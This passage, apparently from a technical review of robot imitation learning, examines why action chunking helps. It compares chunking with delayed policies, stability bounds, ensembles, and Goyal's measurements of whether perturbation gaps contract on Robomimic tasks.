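| Transport | 3.3 | 12.6 | 7.9 | 12.1 | 12.2 |
| Tool Hang | 28.0 | 75.2 | 51.6 | 71.8 | 42.2 |

On Libero-90, the delayed policy did better than chunking. One reason is that people react to what they saw a moment ago. On held-out demonstrations, an observation from ten steps earlier predicted the action better than the current one did. For example, when opening a drawer, the demonstrator stops for several steps after reaching the handle. The images hardly change during the pause, so a policy cannot determine from the current image alone when the pause should end. An older image provides that information by showing how long ago the arm was still moving. π0.5,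 a large pretrained policy, gained much less from chunking on related Libero tasks. Lazzati and colleagues suspect this is partly because its training data had no pauses.

Human timing does not fully explain the benefit of chunking. Across the 90 tasks, the advantage of old observations in predicting actions had little correlation with how much chunking helped. Chunking helped a lot on some tasks where the current observation predicted the actions just as well as old ones did. Lazzati and colleagues attribute this to reduced compounding of errors. An old state is closer to the demonstrations than the current one because the imitator had had less time to drift.

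They prove a bound for plants on which a gap neither grows nor shrinks by itself, such as $x_{t+1} = x_t + u_t$. If the policy's slope is at most one, reacting at every step can double the gap each time. In a chunk of $k$ steps, each action can add at most the gap at the start of the chunk, so the gap grows by at most a factor of $k+1$ per chunk, or about 1.27 per step for $k = 10$. Over 100 steps, this reduces the worst-case growth from a factor of about $10^{30}$ to about $10^{10}$, though the growth is still exponential. A policy with a delay of $k$ steps satisfies the same upper bound.

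### Ensembles and real robots

On Robomimic, fixed delays recovered only part of the benefit of chunking, while random delays recovered nearly all of it. Lazzati and colleagues conclude that a chunked policy acts as an *ensemble*, a group of predictors whose errors partly cancel. The network learns to predict the same action from observations taken at many different times before it, and a fixed delay uses only one of these predictions.

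The best support for this comes from real ensembles. Five separately trained networks that executed chunks together raised success on Tool Hang from 75.2 to 87.6 percent and on Transport from 12.6 to 41.5 percent. Five networks with a fixed delay reached 84.9 percent on Tool Hang, better than a single chunked network, so more accurate predictions can evidently make up for the lack of chunking.

The averaging results fit this explanation less well. Averaging reduced the prediction error on held-out demonstrations, as an ensemble should, but it succeeded in only 42.2 percent of runs on Tool Hang, compared with 71.8 percent for random delays. Something other than prediction accuracy must matter on this task. Increasing the delay from two steps to four reduced success on Tool Hang from 51.6 to 36.1 percent, while increasing the chunk length from five actions to ten raised it from 65.2 to 75.2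 percent.

Lazzati and colleagues found the same pattern on a real Franka arm that put a carrot in a bowl, took bread out of a toaster and put sushi in a cup. Each task had 50 demonstrations, and they ran each method 50 times per task, with the delay and chunk length fixed in advance. Executing one action at a time did poorly. A fixed delay did better but generally fell short of chunking, and random delays matched or slightly outperformed chunking.

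These results hold at 15 to 20 actions per second. At 50 to 60 actions per second, delayed policies could replace chunking only when the robot executed actions in blocks of five. The benefit of chunking also shrank with more data. On Libero-90, the gap between chunks and single actions fell from 39 percentage points with 10 demonstrations per task to 20 points with 50.

### What this leaves of the stability explanation

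Zhang and colleagues write that executing chunks in open loop is key. The delayed policies replan at every step and still do well, which contradicts this claim if it is about what robots need. But their success does not refute the stability argument, which also covers delayed policies.

Suppose the theorem's assumptions hold and the robot executes the action planned $d$ steps ago. Between two runs, that action differs by at most $LC\rho^d$ times the gap $d$ steps ago. The plant turns a lasting difference between inputs into a gap at most $C/(1-\rho)$ times as large. The runs therefore converge if

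$$\frac{L\,C^2\rho^{d}}{1-\rho} < 1,$$

which again requires a delay that grows only logarithmically with $L$ and $C$. With the earlier constants, $d = 51$ is enough. In the example of the stable plant with the wrong expert, every planned action after the first is zero, so a delay of a single step stabilizes the loop.

Chunks and delays both weaken the imitator's reaction to the current state, which prevents destabilizing feedback on a stable plant. Comparing them therefore cannot show whether stability is the reason they work. Lazzati and colleagues' results count against two other explanations, that chunking works by reducing the number of decisions and that it works by keeping consecutive actions consistent with each other.

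### Tracking a single wrong action

A more direct test is to make one action slightly wrong and observe how the plant responds. Aryan Goyal did this in *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking*, using twelve simulated tasks from the Robomimic, MimicGen and RoboCasa collections.

At a chosen state, the simulator changes the first action by a random error about as large as the trained policy's typical error. In the open-loop test, it replays the remaining actions unchanged. In the closed-loop test, the policy replans at every step, and the disturbed and undisturbed runs share the same random numbers so that only the added error makes them differ. Goyal fits a straight line to the logarithm of the distance between the runs over a window of $K$ steps and averages the slope $\lambda$ over eight disturbances. If the distance shrank by a constant factor $\rho$ at each step, the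 slope would be $\ln\rho$. A state counts as expanding or contracting if the slope implies at least a twofold change in distance over the window and is clearly different from zero. Otherwise it counts as unresolved.

The table gives the open-loop shares, in percent, at states from the demonstrations.

| Task | Contracting, unresolved, expanding ($K = 24$) | The same states with $K = 8$ |
|---|---|---|
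| Lift | 0.0, 78.9, 21.1 | 0.0, 30.3, 69.7 |
| Tool Hang | 1.4, 67.4, 31.3 | 1.2, 33.2, 65.6 |
| Coffee | 5.5, 76.1, 18.4 | 5.2, 52.8, 42.0 |
| Open Cabinet | 1.2, 95.6, 3.2 | 2.3, 23.3, 74.4 |

With the longer window, at most 5.5 percent of states were contracting on any task, including among states that the policies reached. Most states were unresolved because the slope was small, not because the measurement was noisy. Some of these states could be contracting slowly, but the median slope was positive on every task.

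Contraction was even rarer with replanning (closed-loop) than without it (open-loop). Where an error expanded during open-loop execution, replanning often made the expansion too small to count, but it almost never made the error shrink. Goyal assumes the human demonstrators' own loops are stable, because people correct their errors, but did not measure them. The test therefore shows that the imitators' loops seldom contract, but it does not measure how much stability was lost in imitation.

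### What the fitting window measures

Shortening the window from 24 steps to 8 changed the classification of many states from unresolved to expanding and left the share of contracting states almost unchanged. Goyal explains that the gap usually widens quickly in the first few steps and then levels off, so a short window captures mostly the initial rise.

An arm that never amplifies errors exponentially can produce this pattern. Suppose a wrong displacement command gives the arm some extra speed, which fades by 30 percent per step. The gap then widens more and more slowly and levels off near 3.3 times its value after the first step. Fitting a line to its logarithm over 8 steps gives a slope of 0.142, well above the threshold of 0.087, so the state counts as expanding. Over 24 steps the slope is 0.026, just below the threshold of 0.029, so the same state counts as unresolved. If the tests used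 displacement commands, as is standard in Robomimic, many states may have been labeled expanding only because of the arm's delay in carrying out the wrong command.

The measurements have other limits. Each test follows a single error, but a policy makes a new one at every step. The simulator disturbs only the commanded movement of the hand, not its rotation or grip. The labels also don't record whether the robot would still complete the task. A gap of a few millimeters may be harmless in free space but make an insertion fail.

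### Where the three accounts conflict

Goyal's measurements conflict most clearly with the theorem's main assumption. Under exponential incremental stability, a gap between trajectories may widen at first but must then close, and most of the gaps Goyal measured hardly closed within 24 steps. Even if they halved every 24 steps, the formula with $C = 2$ and $L = 5$ would require chunks of about 300 steps. Chunks of ten actions work on these benchmarks, so the theorem as stated cannot explain why they work.

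A comparison across tasks is also evidence against it. Lazzati and colleagues measured the benefit of chunking on three of the tasks for which Goyal measured slopes. Chunking raised success by 14 percentage points on Can, where the median open-loop slope was 0.009, by 16 points on Square (0.017) and by 47 points on Tool Hang (0.026). The benefit was largest where the plant damped errors least. Three tasks are too few for a firm conclusion, and success on Tool Hang also had the most room to rise.

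The evidence better fits a weaker version of the stability explanation, in which chunking may help even if the arm does not contract errors, as long as it does not amplify them quickly. An arm under displacement commands roughly preserves existing errors, which is the case Lazzati and colleagues analyze. In that case, acting on older observations slows error growth without stopping it, which can be enough for a task of limited length. On HalfCheetah, where the plant itself seems to amplify errors, long open-loop stretches fail.

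Lazzati and colleagues mostly study which features of chunking improve success when people provide the demonstrations. Pauses and reaction times matter there, and they have nothing to do with the plant. Goyal also cites *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026), which argues that chunks make up for a policy's short memory and that their advantage shrinks when the policy receives a longer history. Zhang and colleagues used a deterministic expert and full state information on Tool Hang, so neither human timing nor missing memory can explain their result. Compounding and ensemble effects could both explain it.

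One could separate those two by running the same arm on the same task with absolute targets and then with displacements. The demonstrated motion would stay the same, but the plant closes gaps by itself with absolute targets and preserves them with displacements. If stability matters, long chunks should be safer with absolute targets. If the benefit comes mainly from the ensemble effect, the type of command should make little difference.
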